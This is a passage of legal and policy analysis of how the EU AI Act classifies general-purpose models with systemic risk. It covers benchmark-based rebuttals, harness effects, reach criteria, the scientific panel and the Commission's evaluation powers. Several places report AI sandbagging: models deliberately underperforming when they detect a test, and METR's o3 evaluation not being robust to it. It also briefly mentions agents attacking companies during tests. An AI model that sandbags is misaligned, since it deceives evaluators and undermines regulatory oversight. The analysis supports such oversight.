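To save money, they suggest testing in stages. A model that scores below 65% on MMLU-Pro would need no further tests, nor would one that scores below 40% on GPQA-diamond and 45% on MATH-level-5 at a later stage. They call these numbers illustrative and want the authority to update the tests and thresholds every six months, replacing any test on which the three best models are within one percentage point of the maximum. By May 2025 they thought HumanEval might be too easy to distinguish the leading models.

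An easy test still has some use in a rebuttal. If the leading models score 98% and the provider's model scores 60%, the provider's model is clearly behind, but the test can't show by how much, because the leading models might also solve much harder problems. If the provider's model scores 95%, the test doesn't help the rebuttal.

Two other studies are less directly relevant. Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation*, ask which models are general-purpose. They measure models against human performance in four cognitive domains, including logical reasoning, and leave the thresholds to the authority. They also note that the software around a model affects its performance, but they don't settle how much of that software to count. *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, from the Joint Research Centre, would combine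 capability tests with tests for particular dangers, such as help with cyberattacks. Under that approach, a provider might need to show that its model is weak in the dangerous fields as well as in general.

### A worked comparison

Suppose the provider of the 200-billion-parameter model described above forecasts an ECI score of 140. That is plausible. In Epoch AI's table, Grok 3 scores 139, although it took about 23 times as much compute as the provider's model, and Mistral Medium 3.5, released in April 2026, scores 142.5.

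Epoch AI put the leading model, GPT-6 Astra, at 167 in September 2026. A model at 140 would be 27 points behind, or just under two years at a rate of 14 to 15 points a year. According to Globaia, Claude Fable 5.2 reached 174 in November, which widens the gap to 34 points, or about 2.3 years at the same rate. A provider that waited those two months to notify could therefore have cited a gap 7 points wider, equal to about half a year's normal progress.

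The lag is slightly smaller when measured from past releases. The frontier passed 140 with OpenAI's o1 in December 2024, which makes the lag 21 months in September 2026 and 23 months in November. It would be sensible for a provider to give the historical date, because it does not depend on progress being linear.

The models that Hobbhahn and colleagues use as references give a rough idea of how far behind the leader a model must be to count as not among the most advanced. In July 2025 they considered o1 or Claude Sonnet 4 a realistic choice, and both are about 5 index points below o3-pro, the leader at that time. GPT-4o, which they had used for illustration in February 2025, was about 14 points below that month's leader. A 5-point margin would put the line at 162 for the September 2026 frontier and 169 for November's, while a 14-point margin would put it at 153 and 160.

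Each row of the following table adds one source of error to the row above it. The increases come from the Llama and DeepSeek figures given earlier and, in the last row, from the difference between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.5 Pro, which uses more compute on each answer.

| Assumption | Score | Gap to 167 (September) | Gap to 174 (November) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The forecast is right | 140 | 27 points, 1.9 years | 34 points, 2.3 years |
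| Training takes 30% more compute | 141 | 26 points, 1.8 years | 33 points, 2.3 years |
| Extra compute also helps more than expected | 143 | 24 points, 1.7 years | 31 points, 2.1 years |
| The provider also trains the model to reason | 150 | 17 points, 1.2 years | 24 points, 1.7 years |
| It keeps improving the model for about a year | 157 | 10 points, 0.7 years | 17 points, 1.2 years |
| It also spends more compute on each answer | 160 | 7 points, 0.5 years | 14 points, 1.0 years |

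Errors in compute and in the scaling law barely affect the provider's case, but leaving out post-training makes it doubtful. Measured against the September frontier, the model crosses the more inclusive line of 153 between its first reasoning version and a year of further work. Measured against the November frontier, it reaches the corresponding line only in the last row of the table. With the narrower 5-point margin, it never reaches the line.

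The table is pessimistic because it assumes that everything goes better than forecast and that the frontier does not advance while the provider improves its model. It also treats the gain from reasoning training as missing from the forecast. A provider whose forecast of 140 already includes that training should leave that row out, and then even the worst case stays below the more inclusive line, though only narrowly in September.

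The gap in this case is therefore manifest if the filing describes the planned post-training and the forecast includes it. If the filing omits post-training, the Commission has good reason to reject it. A score 13 points above the forecast would reach the September line, and DeepSeek gained about that much in a year.

Scores for the finished model would greatly reduce the uncertainty. Epoch's 90% interval is 137.3 to 140.8 for DeepSeek-R1 and 158.7 to 164.4 for GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the leading models of summer 2026. Intervals that far apart would show that the lower-scoring model is not among the most advanced, as long as the tests elicited the models' capabilities.

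Testing a model in a restricted form can understate its capabilities, and this elicitation problem can be as large as the forecasting problem. GPT-5.5 Instant, a quick version for everyday use, scores 15 points lower than GPT-5.5, although OpenAI released them within two weeks of each other. OpenAI may have trained them separately, so the settings may not explain the whole difference. But if a provider tested its model in a similarly restricted form and reported 140, the true figure could be about 155. A score of 155 would be above the more inclusive line in September and below it in November.

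### How the same model gets different scores

The harness, the software around a model in a test, can affect the model's score more than the difference between two generations of models does. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles that people can solve without instructions. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, gave two results for the model on the same day in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026): 99.9% with a harness that uses OpenAI's own features for managing the model's memory, and 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness.

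Both figures are genuine. The standard harness is the same for all models, while the adapted one comes closer to showing what Astra can do at its best. A provider whose model scores 50% on the standard harness could quote OpenAI's figure in a rebuttal and claim to be 50 points behind, even though the gap is 13 points when both models are tested on the standard harness.

The Act's definition doesn't settle which figure to use, though its reference to capabilities "recorded" in the most advanced models suggests their best results. Hobbhahn and colleagues prefer a common harness, which they think need not be the best possible one, because they want to measure differences between models rather than maximum performance. That works if the harness suits all models equally well, but the ARC-AGI-3 results show that it may not. It would be fairest to test each model with the harness that suits it best,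 then repeat the test with a common harness as a check.

The way testers analyse results also matters. In June 2026 METR published three time horizons for one model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and did not consider the figures robust. A provider arguing that its own model was less advanced could have cited whichever figure made the leader look strongest.

The ranking of two models can depend on the scoring method. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* includes results for AA-Briefcase, a test of office work. One model beats another by 66.1% to 61.2% when graders mark the work against a list of criteria, but loses by 1785 to 1800 in Elo ratings, which come from direct comparisons between models.

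Sometimes the benchmark itself is faulty. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks, each taken from a real software project, and the Joint Research Centre study recommends using a sample of them. OpenAI audited 138 tasks that models often failed and announced in February 2026 that at least 59.4% of them had faulty checks that rejected correct solutions. Epoch AI now rates the benchmark as flawed (*SWE-bench Verified*, 2026).

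That makes at least 82 faulty tasks, or 16% of the set, so a random sample of 50 would contain about eight. If no honest solution could pass them, a perfect model would score about 84%, and the best models would bunch together just below that, making a weaker model look closer to them than it is. But OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the tasks in training and so could pass them from memory, which makes the gap look wider. Because the two faults have opposite effects on the gap, nobody can correct a score without knowing which tasks each model had seen.

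### The incentive to score low

Most safeguards around benchmarks protect against inflated scores. Pulse-Z's *The benchmark game* reports that researchers at the Joint Research Centre consider many tests easy to manipulate for a favourable result. In a rebuttal, the favourable result is a low score, and a provider can get one without falsifying anything. It can keep answers short, withhold tools, use one attempt where competitors use several, or stop improving the prompts.

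A mistake by Hobbhahn and colleagues shows how much a faulty setup can lower a model's score. They ranked DeepSeek-R1 31st out of 33 models, below the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, because it kept running out of tokens before it gave an answer. Epoch's index places it less than 3 points behind that month's leader. Its score of 49.9% on MMLU-Pro was low enough that it would have been released at the first stage of the proposed test. Hobbhahn and colleagues acknowledge that their setup was broken, but a provider filing a rebuttal would have no reason to look for the fault.

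Some faults of this kind are easy to spot. MMLU-Pro questions have ten possible answers, so random guessing scores about 10%. Another reasoning model in the demonstration, Alibaba's QwQ-32B-Preview, scored 2.7% on it and 80.5% on HumanEval. A model that writes working programs but does worse than chance on multiple-choice questions almost certainly didn't give its answers in the expected format. Faults that lower a score by only 5 or 10 percentage points can't be spotted this way.

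Hobbhahn and colleagues propose several countermeasures:

- The authority should specify exactly how to run each test. For the question-and-answer tests, the model should reason before it answers, without worked examples in the prompt, and the provider should average three runs on most of them. For tests that require action, the harness should include a command line, Python and an editing tool.
- Providers should not train on the test questions, whether to raise or to lower the score. Statistical analysis or whistleblowers might reveal it if they do.
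- The authority could keep some test questions secret.
- If the authority gets a much better result by the provider's stated method, its result should count.

The last rule is probably the most useful, because it makes weak testing pointless if the authority is likely to check. But the specification omits the token limit, the setting that spoiled DeepSeek-R1's result, although it fixes the form of the prompt, the randomness of the answers and the number of runs.

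They also expect reputation to deter providers from understating scores, since customers avoid models that score low. This deterrent works for published results but is much weaker for a rebuttal, which may stay confidential. A provider could advertise one set of scores and file another. The Commission can at least compare the two, and a provider that files lower scores than it advertises should have to explain every difference in the test settings.

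A filing that allows such comparisons would state the exact model version, the harness and tools, the token limit, the number of attempts, the number of runs and how the provider chose its prompts. It would also include the benchmarks on which the model did well.

A rebuttal should also state whether safeguards were active during testing. Anthropic notes that its scores for Claude Fable 5.2 and two other models come from tests with safeguards on unless it says otherwise. Such scores are useful to customers, who use the models with safeguards on, but they are the wrong measurement for a rebuttal. A model that refuses a dangerous task scores the same as one that cannot do it, and the Commission does not accept mitigations as a reason to remove a model from the systemic-risk class.

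The leading models' results also need scrutiny. According to Aigazine's *Epoch AI updates capability index with stronger benchmarking method*, Epoch AI's capability index (ECI) now uses each model's best result across all settings. If so, a provider that enters its own model with default settings is comparing its default result with its competitors' best ones.

Independent testing addresses the incentive more directly. An evaluator with no stake in the outcome could test the provider's model and the comparison models in the same way, trying several settings for each. Epoch already runs some tests itself and collects other results from independent leaderboards, partly because developers may report only the results that suit them. Even an independent evaluator can be misled, since some models may deliberately perform below their ability when they detect a test.

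A provider would have to give the evaluator access before release, with enough time and computing power to test the model. This is difficult within the two-week notification period and impossible before training. For an early filing, the evaluator could test the smaller models used for the forecast and check the extrapolation. The provider could also promise to send independent results for the finished model. The Commission could run its own tests too, but it would need the provider's settings to explain any differences from the provider's results.

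## How the Commission designates a model below the threshold

To designate a model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP under Article 52(4), the Commission has to show that the model belongs in the systemic-risk class. In a rebuttal, by contrast, the provider has to prove that its model is behind the most advanced ones. The Commission also starts with no information submitted by the provider, because it does not expect providers to notify it of models below the threshold.

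### The legal test

Article 51(1)(b) covers a model that the Commission finds, having regard to Annex XIII, to have "capabilities or an impact equivalent to those set out in point (a)". The drafting is awkward because point (a) sets out only capabilities, so there is no impact to compare against. The reference to capabilities is also redundant on a literal reading, because a model that equals the most advanced ones already satisfies point (a). Point (b) matters because the Commission in practice treats point (a) as a compute condition, which leaves designation as the only practical way to cover capable models trained with modest compute.

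Article 51 refers to high-impact capabilities, which are those of the most advanced models, so the Commission has to compare a model below the threshold with the current leaders, as it does in a rebuttal. Recital 111 uses a different test, which is whether the model has capabilities or an impact "equivalent to those captured by the set threshold". That test alone would be much easier to meet. The threshold still captures Mistral Large and GPT-4, so the Commission could designate almost any good recent model by showing that it matches one of them. But a recital cannot override an article. "Equivalent" is a little looser than "match or exceed", so a court would probably tolerate a small gap between the model and the leaders.

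Under Article 52(4), the Commission "may" designate a model below the threshold, so even one that clearly meets the test is not classified as having systemic risk until the Commission designates it.

### The seven criteria

Annex XIII lists seven criteria, which the Commission must take into account.

| Point | What it covers | Who holds the data | Bears on |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) | Number of parameters | The provider, or anyone if the parameters are public | Capability, indirectly |
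| (b) | Quality or size of the training data, for example in tokens | The provider | Capability, indirectly |
| (c) | Training compute, or substitutes such as estimated cost, time and energy | The provider, and partly its supplier of computing power | Capability, indirectly |
| (d) | Types of input and output, and the state of the art for each | Mostly public | Capability |
| (e) | Benchmarks and evaluations, including autonomy, scalability, adaptability to new tasks and access to tools | Anyone who can test the model | Capability, directly |
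| (f) | High impact on the internal market through reach | The provider and every other company that offers the model | Reach |
| (g) | Number of registered end-users | The same companies | Reach |

The annex attaches no weights to the criteria, and the recital calls for an "overall assessment". The Commission could therefore designate a model that scores low on several criteria, but it would risk losing in court if it ignored any criterion.

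Points (a) to (c) together amount to about one piece of evidence, because compute is roughly the product of parameter count and dataset size. For a model below 10^25 FLOP, that evidence normally counts against designation, so a case based on capability has to rest on points (d) and (e).

Point (d) gives the Commission some flexibility with unusual models. It gives biological sequences as an example of a special type of input or output, and refers to the state of the art for each type. A model that works with both text and genetic sequences might be the best at handling genetic sequences while trailing the best language models, and the Commission could take that into account. The model would still have to be general-purpose, so a tool that only designs proteins would not qualify.

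Point (e) is the most direct criterion. The European Commission expects that a model's autonomy and use of tools could be "decisive" when the model powers AI agents, which carry out actions as well as producing text. This is the clearest sign so far of how the Commission would weigh the annex. Point (e) also shares a difficulty with benchmark testing, because many of the tools come from the harness, the software built around the model. A company that builds a better harness may therefore improve the model's position under point (e) without changing the model.

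The Commission can also specify and update the criteria by delegated act. It could name benchmarks or state how close a model has to be to the most capable models.

### The presumption at 10,000 business users

Point (f) is the only one with a figure. It requires the Commission to presume a high impact on the internal market when the provider has made the model available "to at least 10 000 registered business users established in the Union". Röttger, Hovy and colleagues (2025) reproduce this wording in *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, a study for the Joint Research Centre.

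The presumption based on 10,000 registered business users settles one of the seven criteria, but it does not classify the model as having systemic risk. Passing that number does not oblige the provider to notify anyone.

The figure matches the business-user threshold in the Digital Markets Act's gateway test. That test also requires 45 million monthly users, but the AI Act sets no equivalent threshold, since point (g) lists registered end-users without giving a number. A model sold mainly to small companies could therefore trigger the presumption with fairly few end-users.

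It is also unclear with whom the businesses must be registered, and the guidelines do not settle the point. A provider that sells access through an API (an interface that lets other software use the model) registers its customers and can count them, but a provider that publishes its model's parameters may register nobody. The second provider could be read as having no registered business users, or as having made the model available to every company with an account on the download site, including those that never look at the model. The emphasis on availability rather than use favours the latter reading, though it would make the presumption apply to many obscure models.

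### How to count users

Röttger and colleagues propose a measure of use called reach, which is the number of people who interact directly with a model, for example by typing into a chatbot or sending requests through an API. They exclude people who only read model-generated text, because otherwise almost every internet user would count toward the reach of the major models.

Every company that offers a model would report three numbers each month:

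- registered users of its chat or similar interface who sent the model more than a set number of requests
- unique internet addresses that did so without registering
- API users who did so

The third number alone can be badly misleading, because a single API customer may run an app with a million users. Under the proposal, that customer would report its app's users separately, and the authority would add up all the reports for each model. Some people would appear twice, but Röttger and colleagues expect the effect to be negligible.

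They reject cheaper ways of counting how many people in the EU use a model each month. Download counts, search volume and social media mentions measure popularity rather than use. Surveys fail because most people know they use ChatGPT but not which model answers them.

Two user thresholds would keep the system manageable. Companies would report only if their total users exceeded a threshold, probably in the thousands, which would cover hundreds of companies. Reach would count as a relevant factor only for models with millions of users. Nobody yet has the data to set either threshold well, so Röttger and colleagues suggest collecting reports for several months before attaching consequences to them.

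This standard for reach is far more demanding than 10,000 registered businesses. Applying it also requires information that the Commission may be unable to compel. Much of the use of an open model takes place on other companies' servers, and hosting the model does not by itself make those companies "providers" under the Act. The study leaves open whether the Act allows a duty to report this information.

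### Whether reach alone is enough

The Act's text offers reasonable support for designating a model because of its reach alone. Article 51(1)(b) refers to capabilities "or" an impact, and Recital 111 likewise gives "significant impact on the internal market" through reach as an alternative to high-impact capabilities. Röttger and colleagues conclude that a criterion based on reach is legally feasible.

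The main obstacle is Article 3(65), which limits systemic risk to risk specific to high-impact capabilities. The study focuses mainly on bias. It argues that a widely used model that leans towards one political side, repeats gender stereotypes or spreads errors about climate change could gradually shift what a society believes. It stresses that a model needs no frontier capabilities to do this. If so, the risk it describes is not specific to high-impact capabilities and falls outside the definition.

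Someone defending designation based on reach could reply that Article 3(65) refers to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models as a class, so the model in question need not have them itself. That reading gives the words "or an impact" a separate meaning. But it is hard to reconcile with the guidelines, in which the Commission accepts that a provider can avoid classification by proving that its model lacks high-impact capabilities. It would be strange for the Commission to accept that proof and then designate the same model because many people used it. The Commission nevertheless says it can still designate a model after a successful rebuttal, using the Annex XIII criteria, which include reach.

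The duties that follow from designation only partly address political bias. Red-teaming for weapons knowledge and protecting the parameters from theft, for example, do little about it. Röttger and colleagues examined the third draft of the Code of Practice and found that its four main risks all came from frontier capabilities, with discrimination and harm to democratic processes among the secondary ones. They still considered most of the duties general enough to cover bias. For instance, a provider could add bias evaluations to its regular risk report.

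The Commission can also regulate services with very large audiences under the Digital Services Act. The National Law Review's *European Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, and Roblox Under the Digital Services Act* reports that the Commission designated ChatGPT a very large search engine on 31 August 2026 because it had more than 45 million monthly users in the Union. OpenAI must now assess risks including those to elections, fundamental rights and public security. These risks overlap heavily with the harms that Röttger and colleagues attribute to reach. However, the Act applies to the service, so the designation does not cover other companies' products that use the underlying model.

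A designation based on reach alone would probably be open to challenge. Reach is safer as supplementary evidence, for a model that is somewhat less capable than the leading models but so widely used that the combined effect is comparable. The "overall assessment" allows this, and the Commission would not have to defend a purely quantitative view of influence.

Mistral Medium 3.5, released in April 2026, scores 142.5 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, about 24 points below the leading model in September 2026. If it was trained with less than 10^25 FLOP, the Commission could hardly designate it for its capabilities. It may well have 10,000 business customers in the Union, which would trigger the presumption under point (f), but the Commission's case would then rest almost entirely on the model's reach.

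### Starting a case

The Commission can act on its own initiative in response to anything it learns, including from a benchmark table or a press report. The Brussels Times reports that the Commission has also opened a complaints tool, a whistleblower tool and a channel for companies that build on a model and suspect its provider of breaking the rules.

The other starting point is a qualified alert from the scientific panel. The Commission lists 60 panel members, the maximum, with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh as chair and Nicolas Moës as vice-chair. Members include Yoshua Bengio, who helped write the Code's security chapter, and Marius Hobbhahn, who proposed the benchmark test for high-impact capabilities. Most members work at universities.

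*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets the rules for the panel. Members serve renewable two-year terms. At least four-fifths must be nationals of EU countries, Iceland, Liechtenstein or Norway, and none of these countries may have more than three members. Members may not work for an AI provider or have a contract with one that could affect their independence, and they must publish their declarations of interest.

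Under Article 90 of the AI Act, the scientific panel may issue an alert if it has reason to suspect that a model (a) poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level" or (b) meets the conditions in Article 51. This is a modest standard. The alert need only name a contact at the provider, describe the facts and give reasons, though it may include anything else the panel considers relevant. The panel does not need benchmark results or a compute estimate.

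The vote is the harder part, because an alert needs a simple majority of all members, at least 31 votes, and absent members in effect vote against. The panel can soften this by allowing a silence procedure in its rules of procedure, so that members who do not object count as agreeing. Any member can start preparing an alert at any time, but the Commission pays members only for tasks the AI Office has requested. Members who prepare an alert on their own initiative therefore do so unpaid, on top of their regular jobs.

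The AI Office has two weeks to process a complete alert. If it asks for more information, the two weeks start only when that information arrives. The office then decides whether to request information from the provider, evaluate the model or demand measures. If it does none of these, it closes the alert. The European Commission did not require the office to explain a closure to the panel, although the office must give reasons when it refuses a panel request for information.

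The two-week decision under the regulation covers only the powers in Articles 91 to 93, not designation, which has its own basis in Article 52. An alert can still lead to designation, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026) explains, but the Act sets no deadline for that decision. Read literally, the regulation even requires the office to close an alert so convincing that no further inquiry is needed, because the office would then launch no measure under those articles. The Commission could designate the model and then close the alert.

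### The reference to Article 90(1)(a)

Article 52(4) allows the Commission to designate a model after an alert "pursuant to Article 90(1), point (a)", which concerns a concrete risk. One would expect a reference to point (b), which concerns models that meet Article 51. However, the reference to point (a) appears in the European Commission's consolidated text of 27 July 2026, and the guidelines repeat it.

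It may be a drafting mistake. Article 51(1)(b) refers to qualified alerts without limiting them to one ground, and Article 90 has at least one other inconsistency. It requires every alert to name the provider of the "model with systemic risk concerned", even when the alert was sent because the model is not yet in that class. Recital 163 mentions both grounds and does not distinguish between their consequences.

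But the reference also makes sense as written. A model cannot meet Article 51(1)(b) before the Commission has taken a decision, so an alert under Article 90(1)(b) can sensibly concern only models that already have high-impact capabilities, in practice those above the compute threshold whose providers failed to notify. The Commission has a separate power to designate these models under Article 52(1). *Recital 113*, reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, supports this division because it mentions alerts right after unknown and unreported models. On this reading, point (a) applies to designation under Annex XIII and point (b) to designation for failure to notify.

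The practical effect is small either way. If the panel sends an alert on the wrong ground, the Commission can still use the information and designate the model on its own initiative. The panel can also cite both grounds. It faces an obstacle only if it wants the alert to lead formally to designation under Article 52(4) and its evidence consists of high benchmark scores. It would then have to explain which concrete risk those scores imply.

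### DeepSeek-V3 and R1

DeepSeek's models of the winter of 2024–25 are the best historical test of the criteria. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, but only 37 billion of them work on each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The standard formula gives:

6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

That figure, which counts only the active parameters, is a third of the threshold. Counting all the parameters would have given 6.0 × 10^25, six times the threshold.

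DeepSeek made R1 by training V3 to reason. Under the guidelines, both are the same model, so the compute used to train R1 is added to V3's. To reach the threshold, the reasoning training would have had to use another 6.7 × 10^24 FLOP, twice as much as V3's pre-training. That is very unlikely, since R1 appeared less than four weeks after V3.

In January 2025, the evidence on DeepSeek's R1 under Annex XIII was mixed. Its total number of parameters was high, and the amount of training data was close to that for Meta's 405-billion-parameter Llama model. Its compute and restriction to text counted against designation. Under point (e), however, R1 was less than 3 points behind the leading model on the Epoch Capabilities Index, well within the narrower margin of 5 points that the benchmark proposal for the Joint Research Centre implies. DeepSeek and the companies that hosted its models held the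 figures on reach. Because anyone could download the parameters, the presumption under point (f) might have applied on the broad reading of "made available".

The Commission could have made a good case on that evidence, based almost entirely on benchmarks, provided the tests were run competently. Hobbhahn and colleagues ranked R1 near the bottom because their settings cut off its answers. If the Commission had relied on such a result, it would have seen no reason to act.

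In January 2025, though, the Commission could not yet designate models, because Chapter V only began to apply on 2 August 2025. OpenAI released GPT-5 that August, with a score about 10 points above R1's. By then R1 was outside the 5-point margin but still within the wider 14-point one. DeepSeek kept improving the same line, and in December 2025 V3.2 reached 146.5, less than 4 points below GPT-5's August score. The Commission would have had to assess V3.2, since all the versions count as one model.

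Even if the Commission had designated DeepSeek's model, the decision would have had little immediate effect. The transitional rule would have postponed DeepSeek's duties by two years, to 2 August 2027, probably even for later versions from the same pre-training run. The Commission acknowledges in general terms that models below the threshold may pose systemic risks, and DeepSeek's is the best-known example.

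A model from a new pre-training run in 2026 would not have this protection, but its compute is harder to establish. The formula covers only pre-training, so it gives a minimum for such a model. Developers now use much more compute to teach models to reason. If pre-training took 8 × 10^24 FLOP, further training with a quarter of that amount would bring the total to the threshold. The Commission would have to find out how much compute the further training used before it knew which procedure applied, because a model above the threshold falls under the rules on failure to notify.

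### What designation changes

The duties for models with systemic risk begin only when the Commission informs the provider of its decision. This is fair, since the provider of a model below the threshold could not have known that the Commission would consider it equivalent to the most advanced models.

However, the Act gives the provider no time to prepare. OpenAI has four months, until January 2027, to meet the additional duties for ChatGPT under the Digital Services Act, according to The National Law Review. But a provider designated under the AI Act must evaluate its model, report incidents and maintain adequate security from the day it receives the letter. It may never have built a programme for such evaluations, whereas a company that plans to cross the compute threshold can anticipate the duties. In practice, the hearing that EU law guarantees before an adverse decision would serve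 as a warning, and the Commission could take the provider's late start into account when it considers fines.

Designation also covers more than the version that prompted it, because the Commission treats everything from one large pre-training run as one model. A decision on R1 would therefore have extended to V3 and to the later versions DeepSeek developed from it.

Designating an open model would affect its next version more than the one already in circulation. The provider loses its open-source exemptions and must assess the risks, but it cannot retrieve copies that others have already downloaded. Companies that host those copies do not take on the provider's duties unless they modify the model enough to become providers themselves.

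### Reassessment and the moving frontier

A provider can ask the Commission to reassess the designation once six months have passed. Its request must contain "objective, detailed and new reasons that have arisen since the designation decision". The Commission must take the request into account but "may decide" whether to reassess. If it reassesses and maintains the designation, the provider must wait another six months before asking again. Article 52(5) sets no waiting period if the Commission declines to reassess, so the provider could apparently ask again at once if it still has new reasons.

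The most important open question for providers is whether progress by competitors counts as such a reason, because it may be the only change they can count on. A model that another company releases after the decision is clearly new, and independent test results can make the comparison objective and detailed. The standard for high-impact capabilities also rises as the most advanced models improve, so a model that has not changed can stop meeting it.

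There are two arguments on the other side. The first is that Article 52(5) bases reassessment on the Annex XIII criteria, and most of these describe the model in absolute terms. Its parameters, training data and compute have not changed since the decision. The second is that a dangerous ability does not become harmless because a competitor's model has more of it. If R1 could help someone write malicious code in January 2025, it could still do so in August.

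The second argument is a good reason for caution but fits the Act poorly, since the Act defines systemic risk by reference to the capabilities of the most advanced models, not a fixed level of danger. Criteria (d) and (e), on which a designation for capability would rest, also only make sense in comparison with the state of the art. Progress in the state of the art should therefore count when a model was designated for its capability. This holds even if everyone could foresee the progress, because the reasons must have arisen since the decision but need not have been unexpected.

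If the designation were based on reach, competitors' capabilities would be irrelevant, and the provider would have to show that its user numbers had fallen. Models gain and lose users quickly, so Röttger and colleagues want reach reassessed monthly, a shorter interval than the six-month wait.

At the recent rate of 14 points a year on the Epoch index, a model that was level with the leader when the Commission designated it would be 7 points behind six months later, when the provider can first request reassessment. That exceeds the narrow margin of 5 points, but the provider would have to wait a year to reach the wide margin of 14. R1 fell about 10 points behind in seven months. These figures assume that the provider doesn't update its model. If it keeps improving the model, as DeepSeek did, each update weakens its request.

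### The record so far

As of December 2026, no designation under the AI Act, qualified alert or list of models with systemic risk appears to be public. The AI Office first formally used its investigatory powers in late August, when it sent a round of information requests, according to Mondaq. The designation of ChatGPT that month was under the Digital Services Act.

The panel's short history does much to explain the lack of reported alerts. The Commission appointed the panel only on 1 June 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu, and the enforcement powers began two months later. On 9 October, the panel held a special meeting on incidents in which developers lost control of models, on the monitoring of models and on AI systems that improve themselves. The European Commission's page on that meeting, last updated on 5 November, mentions no alert. This is weak evidence that the panel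 has issued none, because the rules require it to publish its opinions and recommendations but do not clearly require it to publish alerts.

The Commission's failure to publish a list of models with systemic risk is harder to excuse. Article 52(6), which has applied since August 2025, requires it to publish the list and keep it up to date. Epoch AI counted 33 models above the threshold by mid-2025, from 12 developers. The Act's protection of trade secrets could justify leaving out a model that its provider has notified but not yet announced, but hardly one that is already on sale. However, Article 52(6) sets no date for the first edition. Until the list appears, a company that builds on someone else's model has no official way to check whether that model is classified as having systemic risk.

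## How the Commission obtains and checks evidence

Providers hold most of the information needed to decide whether a model belongs in the systemic-risk class, including compute logs, test settings and unpublished scores. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand this information under Articles 91 and 92 of the AI Act. Both articles give it strong powers over a provider that has filed a rebuttal, but they are much less useful for finding out whether a model below the threshold should be designated.

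### Requests for information

Under *Article 91* in the European Commission's edition of the Act, the Commission may request the documentation that a provider must prepare under Articles 53 and 55, and any additional information "necessary for the purpose of assessing compliance". The request must state its legal basis and purpose, what the provider must supply, the deadline, and the fines for false answers. The AI Office may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider. Lawyers may answer on a provider's behalf, but the provider remains responsible for what they supply.

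Article 91 applies to every general-purpose model, whether or not it is classified as having systemic risk. The provider of an unclassified model has no Article 55 documentation, but it normally has the basic documentation, which under Annex XI includes the compute used for training. If the provider is exempt from the basic documentation because its model is open-source, the Commission can still request the compute figure as additional information, since it needs the figure to check whether the provider should have notified it.

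The phrase "assessing compliance" causes difficulty when the Commission is considering designation under Annex XIII. A provider does not breach the Act by having a very capable model below the threshold, or by having many business customers. If the Commission requests user numbers or internal benchmark scores only to decide whether to designate the model, the provider could reply that the request is unrelated to compliance. The Commission can avoid this objection by using Article 91(3), which also lets it request information that the scientific panel needs for its own tasks, including advice on classification.

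### Evaluations of the model

*Article 92* allows the AI Office to evaluate a model after consulting the AI Board, which represents the member states. It may do so to assess compliance if the information gathered under Article 91 is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks at Union level, though the second ground covers only "models with systemic risk". In either case the Commission can request access through an API or other technical means, including source code, and can appoint independent experts to do the testing.

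| Status of the model | Information request (Article 91) | Evaluation (Article 92) |
|---|---|---|
| Above the threshold, rebuttal pending | Yes | Yes, for compliance or for systemic risks |
| Above the threshold, not notified | Yes, to check the duty to notify | Yes, at least if the provider's answers are insufficient |
| Below the threshold, not designated | Yes for compute and the basic duties, doubtful for capability and reach | Doubtful for capability |
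| Below the threshold, designated | Yes | Yes, for compliance or for systemic risks |

The first row follows from the Commission's view that a model stays in the class until the Commission accepts the rebuttal. In the third row, the Commission reads the Act as making compute the trigger for notification, so a capability test would not show whether the provider had broken the duty to notify. The Commission would have to designate the model before it could clearly compel access to investigate the model's systemic risks.

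This matters less once the model is on the market, because the Commission can test the public version like any other customer. Safeguards and usage limits may lower the model's score, but a high score despite them is good evidence of capability, and designation requires a high score. Public access is far less useful for checking a rebuttal, where the provider claims its model scores low.

Sources disagree about how early the Commission's powers apply. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can evaluate models before release. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) cites a New York Times report that the Act generally exempts testing done before release. Lawyers also disagree about whether the Act covers AI agents that attacked other companies during tests, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026).

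Article 3 supports the narrower view that the Commission's powers begin only at release, because it excludes models still in development that have not reached the market. But Article 52 requires providers to report models that will cross the threshold, and the Commission could hardly check those reports if it had to wait until release. The Commission should therefore be able to demand information about a notified model before release, though a provider would have a serious argument against giving access to the model itself.

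### The implementing rules of July 2026

The Commission set out the details in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which it adopted on 20 July and which entered into force on 10 August. Access may extend to the model's parameters, the infrastructure that hosts it, and its internal state while it is running. It may include every level of access the provider's own employees have. The provider must remove technical or other constraints that would materially impede the evaluation.

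Two smaller provisions help prevent providers from manipulating evaluations. The Commission may require the provider to switch off logs that record what the evaluators do, which makes it harder for the provider to learn the test questions and prepare later versions of its model for them. The Commission may also set a minimum speed. A test with 1,000 questions, each run three times with 100,000 tokens per answer, produces 300 million tokens. At 100 tokens per second, that takes about 35 days over one connection but about eight hours over 100 connections, so a provider could obstruct an evaluation by limiting the number of connections.

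The wide access addresses a complaint about existing practice. In its comments on the draft, the Future of Life Institute (2026), an advocacy organisation, pointed out that outside evaluators usually get only "black-box" access. They can send the model questions and read its answers, but not examine its internals. METR, for example, warned that its preliminary evaluation of OpenAI's o3 was "not robust to sandbagging" (deliberate underperformance by the model). Without access to o3's internal reasoning, METR could not have detected sandbagging.

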